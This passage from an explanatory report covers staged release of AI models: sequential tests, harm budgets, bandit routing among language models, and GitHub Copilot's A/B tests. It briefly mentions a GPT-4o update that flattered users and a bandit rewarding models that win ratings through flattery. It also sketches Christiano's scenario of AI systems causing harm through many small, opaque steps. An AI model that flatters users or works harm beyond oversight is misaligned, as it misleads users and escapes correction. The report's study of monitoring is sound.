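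where n is the number of bad events so far with the new version and L is the number that the control's rate predicts. Suppose the old model seriously harms someone in 1 of 100,000 conversations. After 60,000 conversations with the new model, L is 0.6. If six people have come to harm by then, M is about 49, and the developer should withdraw the model. The rate may rise and fall with the time of day, as long as L follows it.

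A test that can be checked at any time is less precise, for the same amount of data, than one checked only once. For the test that Lindon and colleagues use at Netflix, the margin of error after 5,000 observations is about twice as wide, so equal precision takes roughly four times the data. The wider margin allows for checks far beyond the 5,000th observation, which is also why the test raised no false alarms in the simulation. The loss of precision is worth accepting for large faults, which the test finds long before a fixed test would have ended.

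Two Netflix cases show how early that can be. In one, a new version of the app made videos slower to start, and the test detected the problem after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the test detected it after 11 seconds. Netflix's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and colleagues set the test to alert developers when it found a fault, but the same signal can trigger an automatic rollback. Adobe also uses the approach, in a commercial service that lets customers monitor their tests continuously. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe the service, and their checks of it on thousands of real experiments, in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

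A chatbot developer can copy this directly for crashes, slow replies and sudden jumps in refusals. Bad answers are harder to handle, because software can only roll back automatically on something it can count. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on small trial releases mostly concerns ordinary software, with little formal work on AI models whose inputs keep shifting. Running a control at the same time solves part of that problem, but not if the developer trained the new model on data that the shift had already spoiled.

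### The price of learning about rare harm

Netflix could find a fault in seconds because every press of the play button produces a measurement. Serious harm from a chatbot is rare, so a developer usually can't tell whether a model has made it more common until several people have been harmed.

The number follows from the formula for group size, n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where δ now stands for the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the old model seriously harms one person in every 100,000 conversations and the new one harms two. The variance of a rare event is almost equal to its rate, so σ² is about 1.5 in 100,000, the average of the two groups, and δ is 1 in 100,000. With the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, each group needs 2.4 million conversations. If every conversation involves a different person, the new model harms 48 people during the test, including 24 whom the old one would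 not have harmed.

The figure of 24 doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. If the rates are 1 and 2 in a million, the test needs ten times as many conversations, but each conversation is a tenth as likely to do the extra harm. Only the ratio between the rates matters. If the new model multiplies the rate by r, the number of extra people harmed is about

8(r + 1)/(r − 1)

with two equal groups. With a very large control it is 8r/(r − 1), because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the new model's own count.

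| Change in the rate of harm | Extra people harmed, equal groups | Extra people harmed, very large control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 168 | 88 |
| 50% higher | 40 | 24 |
| Doubled | 24 | 16 |
| Tripled | 16 | 12 |

The smaller the increase in harm, the more people will be harmed by a test that can reliably detect it. A model that makes a harm 10% more common is much less dangerous per conversation than one that doubles it, but detecting the smaller increase takes so many more conversations that the test harms more people in total.

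Suppose the product handles 10 million conversations a day, and the control gets every conversation that doesn't go to the new model. The developer runs the test until it has enough data to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000.

| Traffic share of the new model | Time needed | Extra people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 days | 16 |
| 10% | 1.7 days | 17 |
| 50% | 12 hours | 24 |

Cutting the share from 50% to 1% makes the test take 32 times as long and spares eight people, mostly because the control group is larger. So if the developer waits for a statistical answer, a small traffic share delays this kind of harm but prevents little of it. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about revenue. If a feature lowers revenue by 1%, testing it for two weeks at a 10% share loses more than testing it for two days at 50%, and in their example only the test at 50% is large enough to detect the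 loss.

Stopping after a fixed time doesn't solve the problem either. A one-week test at 1% would harm about seven extra people and have roughly an even chance of missing the fault. If it misses the fault and the developer releases the model to everyone, the model will harm 100 extra people a day, far more than the 16 or 24 harmed in total by a test that finds the fault.

The developer can reduce harm further by checking results continuously and stopping the test early, which helps most with the worst faults. Suppose the new model makes the harm ten times as common. A fixed test planned to detect a doubling would run for 1.6 million conversations and harm about 144 extra people. With the formula from Lindon and Kallus, the stake would typically pass 20 at the sixth case, after about 60,000 conversations and five extra people harmed. If the new model only doubles the rate of harm, stopping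 early reduces the harm only slightly, because the stake typically passes 20 after 26 cases, 13 of them extra, compared with 16 extra in the fixed test.

A person reading the conversations may detect harm faster than any test. The arithmetic is for cases where nobody can tell whether the new model was the cause, such as a user who ends up in hospital for reasons nobody can trace. If a model tells someone to mix bleach with ammonia, one case is enough to show that the model is dangerous. The developer can also count dangerous answers instead of injuries. Dangerous answers are more common, and in a shadow test they reach no users.

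Running several variants multiplies the harm done by testing. If three candidates each double the rate of some harm, detecting this separately in each one means harming about 16 extra people per candidate, 48 in all. Testing the candidates one after another would harm just as many people if the developer went through all three, but the developer could stop after the first and look for the same fault in the others before anyone used them.

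### Low stakes and high stakes

A harm budget covers only the harm that the developer measures. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well with the users who tried it in advance, so a budget based on user approval would have recorded a gain, but the update turned out to flatter people. LinkedIn's rule partly guards against this by using the size of an effect and ignoring its sign, so a large unexpected improvement also counts as a risk. Xu and colleagues chose this because they had seen apparent gains turn out to be bad.

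The harm also has to appear while the test is running. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) deals with a simple case, a memory leak that gradually fills a device's memory until the program crashes. The method accounts for devices that joined the test at different times and may not have crashed yet. Harm from a chatbot's bad advice, for example about a pension, can take months to appear, and by then the model may have been released to everyone.

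Delayed harm weakens a limit even when the developer stops in time. *agent-risk* (2026) tested a rule that halts an AI agent partway through a task when it seems headed for harm. The rate of harm under this rule was predicted from recorded runs to be 3.9% of tasks, and it was 3.0% in 1,000 live runs. But the rule had stopped 372 of the 1,000 recorded runs before any harm occurred, and the prediction counts all of those as safe. If more than 16% of them went on to cause harm anyway, for instance because the agent left a job half done, the true rate would be above 10%. Similarly, a developer who withdraws a model and counts the harm as over may miss harm that appears later.

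Li and colleagues measure harm as a net sum, so small gains for many people can cancel a serious loss for one. If 1,000 users save a minute each and one loses 900 minutes, the release counts as a net benefit. Lindon and colleagues saw this problem at Netflix, where the same added delay matters more to a viewer whose connection is already slow, so they compare the whole distribution of delays and not just the average. Li and colleagues' general version lets the developer choose another measure, such as the worst result across several metrics, but the developer still has to decide how many wasted minutes equal one injury.

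The most serious gap is that the tolerance limits how often a release goes over budget, but not by how much. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 million chance per conversation of helping to cause a catastrophe and is otherwise harmless. A test of 100,000 conversations then has about a 1% chance of helping to cause one. That satisfies a tolerance of 1%, and in the other 99% of cases the developer sees no harm and raises the model's share of conversations.

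In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Mistakes are then tolerable because people can correct the system before the mistakes add up to something irreversible.

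He also states this formally. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, k the delay before the system can learn from it, and T the number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

Over a million decisions, that is about 1,000 times ρk (ignoring a constant factor), or a thousandth of ρk per decision, and this average shrinks as the system keeps learning. Christiano notes that mathematicians can prove such a bound only for models simpler than neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for neural networks too. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before anyone can react, is small compared with everything at stake.

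A harm budget needs much the same condition. Continuous checking reduces k from weeks to minutes, and a small traffic share reduces the number of decisions a faulty model makes in that time, but neither changes ρ. The methods in this section work well for a chatbot that sometimes gives a clumsy summary or a wrong date, because ρ is tiny. But a single case may be unacceptable if a model could help someone build a weapon or an agent could wipe a hospital's records. The developer then has to look for the fault before releasing the model to anyone, however small its traffic share.

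Low stakes in each decision don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards prevent any sudden disaster, but AI systems make things worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Each step could fit within a harm budget, and if nobody can recognise the steps as harmful, the developer will record no harm.

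## Bandits: shifting traffic while learning

When a single bad answer does little damage, a developer can let a bandit algorithm decide how much traffic each model gets. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds can keep playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try the others in case they pay better (exploration). A developer with several models has the same choice on every request.

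### Regret

Suppose a developer has three models. Model A satisfies 50% of users, B satisfies 52% and C satisfies 45%, but the developer doesn't know this. Over some period, 30,000 people send one request each. If all of them got B, 15,600 would be satisfied. Regret is the shortfall from that ideal:

regret = sum over all requests of (best model's success rate − served model's success rate)

Each person who gets A adds 0.02 to the regret, and each person who gets C adds 0.07. An equal split gives each model 10,000 people, so the regret is 200 + 700 = 900 satisfied users.

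The usual rule of thumb gives 10,000 people per model for detecting the 2-point gap between A and B, so this is a sensible group size for an A/B test. But the same rule gives only about 800 per model for the 7-point gap between B and C. The other 9,200 people who get C have a worse experience, and the developer learns little useful from them.

### Three algorithms

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest bandit. It serves the model with the best record so far, except on a small fraction of requests, called epsilon, when it picks a model at random. With epsilon at 10% and B in the lead, B gets 93.3% of requests and the other two get 3.3% each. This results in 3 fewer satisfied users per 1,000 requests than sending every request to B. The loss continues however clear the result becomes, unless the developer reduces epsilon over time.

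An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to each model's observed success rate and serves the model with the highest total. For example, the margin could be 1/√n, where n is the number of requests the model has had. If each model has had 100 requests and performed exactly at its true rate, the margin is 10 points and the totals are 60% for A, 62% for B and 55% for C. B gets the next request. Its margin shrinks as it gets more requests, and after about 156 in all, its total has fallen to 60%, so A starts getting requests too. C gets no more until the totals for A and B have both fallen to 55%, by which time B has had about 1,100 requests and A 400.

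With a margin this narrow, a model that starts badly might never get another request. If B satisfied only 39 of its first 100 users, its total would be 49%, while A's would settle at about 50%. The standard version therefore uses √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of requests to all models so far. The margin of a model that gets no requests then slowly widens until the algorithm tries it again.

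Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each model's success rate. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually a Beta distribution, as *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) explains. The distribution narrows as results come in. For each request, the algorithm draws one random value from every model's distribution and serves the model with the highest draw. A model's share of traffic therefore equals the current probability that it is the best. If each model has had 100 requests and performed at its true rate, B gets about 56% of traffic, A 35% and C 8%. After 1,000 requests each, B gets 81%, A 19% and C less than 0.1%.

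| Method | People who get C, out of 30,000 |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 10,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon 10% | about 1,000 |
| UCB, margin 1/√n | about 170 |
| UCB, margin √(2 ln t / n) | about 2,000 |
| Thompson sampling after an equal split of the first 3,000 | just over 1,000 |

These figures assume the models perform close to their true rates, and the results of any single run would vary by chance. All the bandits keep at least 8,000 people from getting the worst model. According to *IC-Cache* (2025), a paper on a system for serving language models, Thompson sampling in the long run serves an inferior model about log(T)/gap² times in T requests. By that rule, A gets about 12 times as many requests as C because its gap is much smaller. A then adds about 3.5 times as much regret as C, so models nearly tied with the best cause most of a bandit's regret.

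A short A/B test also limits the number of people who get C. If the developer splits the first 3,000 requests equally and then gives everyone the leader, only 1,000 people get C. But there is about a 19% chance that A will be ahead of B at that point, in which case 540 fewer users will be satisfied over the remaining 27,000 requests. A bandit would still be sending some requests to B and could correct the mistake.

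### Choosing for each request

A model that is worse on average may still be the best one for legal questions or for Portuguese. A contextual bandit accounts for this by predicting each model's success from the features of the request. The best-known test of the idea is in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), which introduced the LinUCB algorithm and tested it on data from Yahoo's front page. The page's most prominent panel featured one article from a pool that editors refreshed hourly.

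They described each reader with six numbers, based mostly on how closely the reader resembled five groups with similar tastes. For a reader with features x, LinUCB gives each article the score

x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted chance of a click, with weights θ learned from earlier readers. The second is the margin for uncertainty. The matrix A summarises the readers who have already seen the article, so the margin is wide for a reader unlike any of them. The parameter α controls how much the algorithm explores.

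Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles during a random sample of visits in May 2009. The researchers used 4.7 million of these visits to tune the algorithms and about 36 million from the following week to compare them. They simulated a site that learns from one group of readers and shows a second group the article that currently looks best. The table gives click rates relative to picking articles at random.

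| Algorithm | Readers who get the current best guess | Readers the algorithm learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ignoring reader features | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| UCB, ignoring reader features | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| Epsilon-greedy with reader features | 1.77 | 1.31 |
| LinUCB | 1.80 | 1.65 |

LinUCB's headline gain of 12.5% compares the first and last rows. Most of that gain came from using reader features, since epsilon-greedy improved nearly as much when it used them. Better exploration mainly helped the readers the algorithm was learning from, whose click rate was about a quarter higher under LinUCB than under either form of epsilon-greedy. Better exploration also mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shares what it learns between articles beat plain epsilon-greedy by 20%.

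### Testing on logged data

The researchers tested these algorithms by replaying the log of random choices, not by serving live readers. For each logged visit, the algorithm picked an article. If the reader had seen that article, the researchers kept the visit and let the algorithm learn from whether the reader clicked. Otherwise they discarded the visit.

This gives an unbiased result because the original choice was random. With K articles, each visit has a 1 in K chance of a match, regardless of who the reader is or which article the algorithm picks, so the remaining visits are a fair sample. With three models, a replay of 30,000 requests needs about 90,000 logged ones. The method also assumes that each visit is independent of the last. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the previous answer, so replay suits single exchanges better than long conversations.

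The log doesn't have to come from an even split, as long as the developer recorded the probability of each choice. A new rule for assigning models then has the estimated value

(1/n) × sum of (outcome ÷ logged probability), over requests where the new rule agrees with the log

Suppose the old system gave every request an 80% chance of going to A and a 10% chance each of going to B and C. The developer wants to estimate how well a new rule would work if it sent coding questions to B and everything else to A. Each coding question that went to B counts ten times, because on average nine similar questions went to A or C. A developer can use this method to evaluate a new recommendation or routing model that has never served anyone, as long as the old system had some chance of making each choice the new model would make. Plain UCB always serves the model with the highest score, so its logs are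 poorly suited to this method. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling choose partly at random, which makes their logs more useful.

A new chatbot model is harder to evaluate because it writes answers that no user has seen. In principle, the developer can weight each logged answer by how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old one was. But if the new model makes each word 2% more likely, a 500-word answer gets a weight of about 20,000, and a few such answers largely determine the result. Logged probabilities work well for choosing between existing models, but someone still has to judge a new model's answers.

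### Staying close to the control

All the algorithms above can do badly at the start, when they have little data. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any moment while it looks for a better website. They require that, after every request,

expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the control would have earned so far

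where α is the fraction the company is willing to lose. A developer could meet this condition by serving only the control until it had built up a large reserve. Wu and colleagues propose a better algorithm, Conservative UCB, which checks before each request whether serving the model that UCB prefers could break the condition, even on a pessimistic estimate of that model's quality. If it could, the algorithm serves the control.

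Suppose A is the control, with a known success rate of 50%, and α is 10%. The company has to average at least 45%, so each request to A adds 0.05 to the reserve. An untried model might have a success rate of zero, so trying it once uses 0.45. Nine requests to A therefore add enough to the reserve for one request to a new model, which starts with a tenth of the traffic. As evidence builds up that the new model is decent, trying it uses less of the reserve and its share can grow.

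The guarantee holds with a high probability that the developer sets in advance. Its price is slower learning. Leaving out constant factors, the worst-case regret of ordinary UCB over n requests with K alternatives is √(KnL), where L grows only with the logarithm of n. With μ₀ for the control's success rate, Conservative UCB adds

K × L / (α × μ₀)

Halving the permitted loss doubles this extra term, but the term hardly grows with n, so it matters less the longer the service runs. Building the whole reserve first is much worse because it multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example. Wu and colleagues also prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, no algorithm can meet the condition with less regret in the worst case. If the control is already the best model, the protection adds no regret.

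*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to requests with features, and *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that simple changes to the safety check can improve performance significantly.

The permitted loss grows with traffic, whereas a harm budget caps the total. Over a million requests, a 10% allowance permits the loss of 50,000 satisfied users. An ordinary bandit offers neither protection, and Li and colleagues found that losses under Thompson sampling depended very unpredictably on its tuning.

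### Who bears the exploration

Even when a bandit's total regret is low, much of it can fall on a few people. Suppose the bandit learns separately about each language and needs 1,000 requests to rule out a bad model. It will send that model 0.1% of the requests in a language with a million requests, but 10% in a language with 10,000.

Sharing data between groups reduces this burden, but it can also harm the smaller group. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example about driving directions. Two bridges lead to the same place, and 95% of drivers can reach only the top one. Of the remaining 5%, one in twenty can use either bridge and the rest can reach only the bottom one. A UCB algorithm gets plenty of data about the top bridge from the majority, so it sends the drivers who can use either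 bridge over the bottom one to learn more about it. If the top bridge is faster, those drivers lose time because of the majority's data. If the algorithm had served only the minority, it would have had more data about the bottom bridge than the top one and sent those drivers over the top.

The majority's data helps these drivers if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two results, but the losses in their example are tiny. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 and about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so the total loss is at most about 2.5. A developer would have to measure how large the loss is in a real product.

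Deliberate exploration may also be unnecessary. A greedy algorithm always serves the model that looks best for the current user, so nobody gets one it rates lower for them. If users vary enough, A will look best for some and B for others, and the algorithm will keep collecting data on both. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove that with two options, the greedy algorithm performs about as well in the long run as standard bandits. They mainly require that users on either side of any straight dividing line still vary in every feature. Under a similar condition, Raghavan and colleagues show that the harm from the majority's data almost disappears.

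With more than two options, or with users who are too alike, the greedy approach succeeds only some of the time. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts without exploration and switches to a standard bandit only if a statistical test shows that it isn't learning fast enough. They also cite a study by Bietti and colleagues in which a greedy algorithm beat a wide range of bandits on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. That is encouraging, but if a developer adds a good new model that starts with a low performance estimate for every kind of user, a greedy algorithm won't try it.

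### Choosing among language models

Several recent systems, called routers, use bandits to decide which language model answers each request. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) compared several methods on the RouterBench benchmark. In one of its three settings, random selection scored 0.45, epsilon-greedy 0.58, LinUCB 0.61 and a linear form of Thompson sampling 0.63. Random selection splits traffic equally, so these bandits gave clearly better service than an equal split.

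An equal split is a weak baseline, however, because a developer can also pick one good model and use it for everything. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *OrcaRouter*, using ten models, 8,400 test questions and a score that combines accuracy and cost. Using DeepSeek-chat for every question scored 70.3. Four routers trained only on bandit feedback, which showed them one model's result per training question, scored about the same, between 69.8 and 70.7.

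The router scored higher, at 72.1, when its training began with questions that all ten models had answered. It got 75.5% of questions right at a cost of $1.00 per 1,000, while DeepSeek-chat got 70.3% right for $0.10. Picking the best of the ten models for each question would have scored 80.7, so the router still had much room to improve. This is a reason for developers to collect every candidate's answers in a shadow test before a bandit starts routing users' requests, if graders or software can score those answers.

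The router was also unstable. Rewording a question changed which model the router chose in 16.7% of cases. A rule for breaking near-ties reduced this to 2.4% but lowered the score by about 0.9 points.

Published results from live traffic are scarcer and measure different outcomes. ZenML's *Cost-Efficient LLM Routing with Online Learning and Thompson Sampling* describes a router at Ramp, a financial software company that processes trillions of tokens a day. Thompson sampling helped Ramp choose among models and service tiers, cutting costs by more than 25% and reducing errors. But the router learned about delays and failed requests, and a model that responds quickly and reliably can still give wrong answers.

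Two other live studies used bandits to choose messages rather than models. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) tested messages meant to encourage healthy behaviour. In some conditions, a language model chose the persuasion technique itself, while in another a contextual bandit chose the technique and the language model wrote the message. The average helpfulness rating was 3.79 both with the bandit and with the language model alone. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

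Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) ran Thompson sampling on 50 advertising texts at Meta (*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*). The best AI-written text got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written one. The text that a prediction model had ranked first came 43rd in the live test, so the company couldn't have relied on the model alone. These results show that the method runs at scale, but not whether a bandit choosing among chatbots gives users better answers.

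One obstacle is getting a reward at all. The abstract of *The 50% Cheaper Agent*, a 2026 DevConf.CZ talk, points out that users of real products rarely label answers as good or bad. It suggests scoring each answer by whether software could parse it, how fast it came and whether the agent had to retry. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) assumes the user gives a yes or no after every answer. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) ask users to judge pairs of answers, and report that their bandit found suitable models for people at lower cost. Both kinds of feedback are more direct evidence of satisfaction than speed is, but users have to provide it.

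### Late results, drift and missing harms

Bandits work best when results arrive within seconds. Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* explains that the company cares about whether listeners stay for several weeks, so a bandit would have to wait that long before it could adjust the shares. If the outcome takes four weeks to measure and the shares start equal, traffic stays evenly split for the first four weeks. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) handles shorter delays by storing each request's features, so the router can still learn from a rating that arrives hours later. To use a bandit for retention, the developer needs an early measure that predicts it, and the bandit will optimize that measure even where it fails to predict retention.

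Spotify also notes that behaviour drifts, for example between Monday mornings and Friday evenings. Changes in the models cause a similar problem, because old results can hide a recent decline. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses two remedies with Thompson sampling. One gradually reduces the weight of old results, and the other drops all but the most recent.

Taberner-Miller tested the first remedy in a router with a spending limit by making one of three models about 18% worse partway through a simulation. The router received no signal that the model had changed. Under a moderate limit, it cut that model's share of traffic from 71% to 50%, and the share rose only to 54% after the model's quality returned. The simulation used stored answers and an AI judge, and Taberner-Miller notes that noisy human feedback and live delays remain untested.

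Forgetting also makes it harder to separate similar models. In that router, a result keeps 37% of its weight after 333 requests. With yes-or-no outcomes, even if one model received every request, its estimated success rate would have a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, which is too large to tell B's 52% from A's 50%.

The developer also learns less about the losing models. If C gets 1,000 requests instead of 10,000, the standard error of its success rate is 1.6 points instead of 0.5. The estimate tends to be too low, because a model with unlucky early results gets fewer later requests that could correct it. This may not matter if the developer only wants to serve the best model. To learn why C failed, or whether it has a rare fault that the next version might inherit, the developer can guarantee every model a minimum share of requests, such as 5%, and use the logged probabilities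 to correct the estimates, but this sends more people to a model that is probably worse.

The most direct safety objection to a bandit is that it allocates traffic using only its reward. Suppose B seriously harms one user in 1,000 in a way that the satisfaction score doesn't record. With an equal split, B serves 10,000 people and harms about 10 of them. If a bandit gives B 25,000 requests, B harms about 25 people. A bandit would also send more traffic to a model that gets high ratings through flattery.

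The developer can subtract a penalty from the reward. Bao and colleagues do this for cost, delay and badly formatted answers, and the developer could do the same for harm if they can detect it. But the developer has to weigh harm against small gains, as with a harm budget, and a large penalty for a rare event makes the reward very noisy. If one harmed user counts as much as 100 satisfied ones, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 raises the reward's variance from 0.25 to about 10. Spotify considers such combined rewards too complicated for most of its teams and prefers A/B tests, which let a team watch several guardrail metrics separately.

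Spotify still uses contextual bandits to personalise its product, but it tests each one as a feature, using an A/B test to compare the whole bandit with an earlier version or a fixed choice. TensorZero's *Bandits in your LLM Gateway* describes open-source software that instead runs the experiment itself as a bandit on live requests to language models.

Spotify's arrangement is safer for a developer that wants to measure harm as well as satisfaction. In the three-model example, the developer could keep a random 10% of people on A and let a bandit divide the rest among all three models. Even if B is the best, keeping those 3,000 people on A means only 60 fewer satisfied users, and the developer can use them as a stable comparison group to check for harms that the reward doesn't measure.

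## Field experiments: A/B tests of AI models in products

### How often a change helps

Most changes that companies test don't help, even though the people who built them expected them to. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes an A/B test of six designs, including the existing one, for the house-search box on the MSN Real Estate website. In a contest to guess the winner, three of 21 people were right, about as many as expected by chance. The winning design raised revenue from referrals by almost 10%.

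Kohavi (2012) recalled that only a third of the ideas tested across Microsoft improved the metric they targeted. According to slides by Dmitriev (2016), another third made no significant difference, and the remaining third made things significantly worse. Other reported success rates are lower. GrowthBook, which sells testing software, lists 15% for Bing and 10% for Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads. At Airbnb, where Kohavi later worked, about 20 of 250 ideas for improving search succeeded, according to an interview with AB Tasty. Many of those ideas were machine-learning algorithms, so this figure is the closest to an AI developer's situation.

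A low success rate also makes a good result less trustworthy. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really help. With 80% power, its tests detect 80 of those. Of the 900 that don't help, about 22 will look significantly better by chance, because a 5% false alarm rate divides evenly between apparent gains and apparent losses. More than a fifth of the apparent successes are therefore false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the general formula:

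false share = α(1 − s) / (α(1 − s) + power × s)

Here s is the share of ideas that help, and α is 0.025.

| Where | Ideas that succeed | Apparent successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Netflix, Google Ads | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

Small tests are much less reliable. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a publicised test in which 12 of 75 visitors to a new web page took the desired action, compared with 3 of 82 on the old page, a gain of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. But the test had only about 3% power, so even at a company where a third of ideas succeed, a significant result from such a test would be false 63% of the time.

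The technical publisher O'Reilly warns that the published success rates cover a tiny part of what companies do, mostly changes that are easy to test, such as new layouts, adverts and wording. A new language model is a bigger change, and its chance of helping may well be higher than 10%. These rates are still the main evidence against releasing changes on judgement alone, because the failed ideas had also passed internal review.

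They also give a rough idea of how many candidates to test. If each candidate independently has a one-in-three chance of beating the control, there is a 70% chance that at least one of three will do so. If each has only a 10% chance, that falls to 27%, and the developer needs seven candidates to raise it above 50%. By Microsoft's figures, though, one of the three would typically be worse than the control, and the users assigned to it would have a worse product for as long as the test ran.

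### GitHub Copilot's 24 candidates

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft, gives an unusually full record of this process for a language model. GitHub Copilot suggests code while programmers type in the editor VS Code. It used to rely on one model to complete the text at the cursor, a second to propose edits nearby, and a third to propose edits further away. The team replaced all three with a single model in two stages, first merging the two editing models and then adding completion. They A/B tested 24 candidates and released two, one at the end of each stage.

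For each test, the team randomly sampled a new "small fraction" of VS Code's users and split them equally between the candidate and the current system. The tests ran for five to 14 days, most for at least a week. The team compared 12 metrics, including how many suggestions people accepted, dismissed or ignored, how much of the accepted code they kept, and how quickly suggestions appeared. A candidate had to achieve its aim, such as faster suggestions, without a statistically significant loss on any guardrail metric.

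Two successes in 24 is about 8%, the same rate as Airbnb's. The comparison is loose, because the Copilot candidates mainly had to match the old system, and many were revisions of earlier ones. The team stopped four of the tests early, mostly because interim results showed clear regressions.

The largest published regression came when the team tested removing the separate completion model. The merged editing model could also write completions and had passed 92% of the single-line tests in an offline benchmark. But people who had only the merged model accepted 22% fewer suggestions than people who also had the completion model, and they kept 19% less suggested code after 30 seconds. A developer that had switched everyone at once would probably have noticed a drop that large, but only after every user had received the worse product.

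The final model, which does all three jobs, scored higher than the merged editing model on every part of the same benchmark. In an A/B test in the existing editor software, however, it raised dismissals by 12% and cut the code people kept after 30 seconds by 13%. The two comparisons have different baselines, since the control in the A/B test also had the completion model. The team then changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions. After these changes, with the same model, dismissals were 10% below the control's, and the fall in kept code was only 3%, which could be due to chance. One of the changes, which stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, cut dismissals by 22% on its own.

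The same model therefore looked worse or better than the control depending on the software around it. A developer that tests several models in one interface may reject a good one because the interface suits its predecessor.

Speed also affects the results. When the team ran the final model with an acceleration method designed for its predecessor, suggestions took 11% longer to appear and people accepted 8% fewer of them. A test that counts acceptances can therefore favour a fast model over a slower one with better suggestions.

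### What the A/B tests and benchmarks missed

In the second round of tests, two candidates had acceptable benchmark scores and no significant losses with users. Staff who tried them found that the candidates made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines. Averages over all suggestions can hide a fault that affects only some of them. The team turned failures like these into 19 test cases and used them to screen later candidates before any A/B test.

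The offline benchmarks were not a dependable substitute for testing with users either. For the 20 candidates that completed an A/B test, Gong and colleagues compared scores on five benchmarks with changes in users' behaviour. None of the correlations they show was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. On one benchmark, candidates with higher scores tended to get more dismissals, perhaps because they made more suggestions. The most promising benchmark used a language model to judge each new suggestion in light of how a user had reacted to an earlier one, and candidates that scored well on it tended to get fewer dismissals.

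With at most 10 candidates in each stage, the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship. Earlier screening had also removed the weakest candidates, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Benchmarks may still be good at rejecting bad models even if they can't rank the remaining ones, and finding a model's faults at the benchmark stage is safest for users.

### Guardrails in practice

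A guardrail metric protects users only if the test is large enough to detect a loss. In the test behind Copilot's first release, suggestions appeared 6.8% faster, the model generated 59% fewer tokens per response, and no guardrail showed a significant loss. But the 95% interval ran from a 12% fall to a 7% rise for accepted suggestions, and from a 3% fall to a 35% rise for dismissals. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant difference doesn't prove two systems are equally good. They released this candidate even though they write that they delay a release when the results are too uncertain to rule out regressions.

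A stricter rule would set a tolerable loss in advance, such as 5% of accepted suggestions, and reject any candidate whose margin of error included a larger loss, as this one's did. The team would have needed nearly 90 times as many users to narrow that margin from about 9 points either way to 1.

Testing many metrics creates the opposite problem. Twenty completed tests with 12 metrics each make 240 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 12 of those would look significant even if every candidate were identical to its control. Gong and colleagues say they didn't adjust their p-values for the number of metrics or candidates. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.004 for 12 metrics.

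The final model's faster display easily passes this threshold, but the 10% fall in dismissals, the second stage's main result, does not (p = 0.045). Adjusting for the 24 candidates as well would make the threshold even stricter. The team also chose the winner using the same tests whose results it reports, so some of the measured improvement is probably luck.

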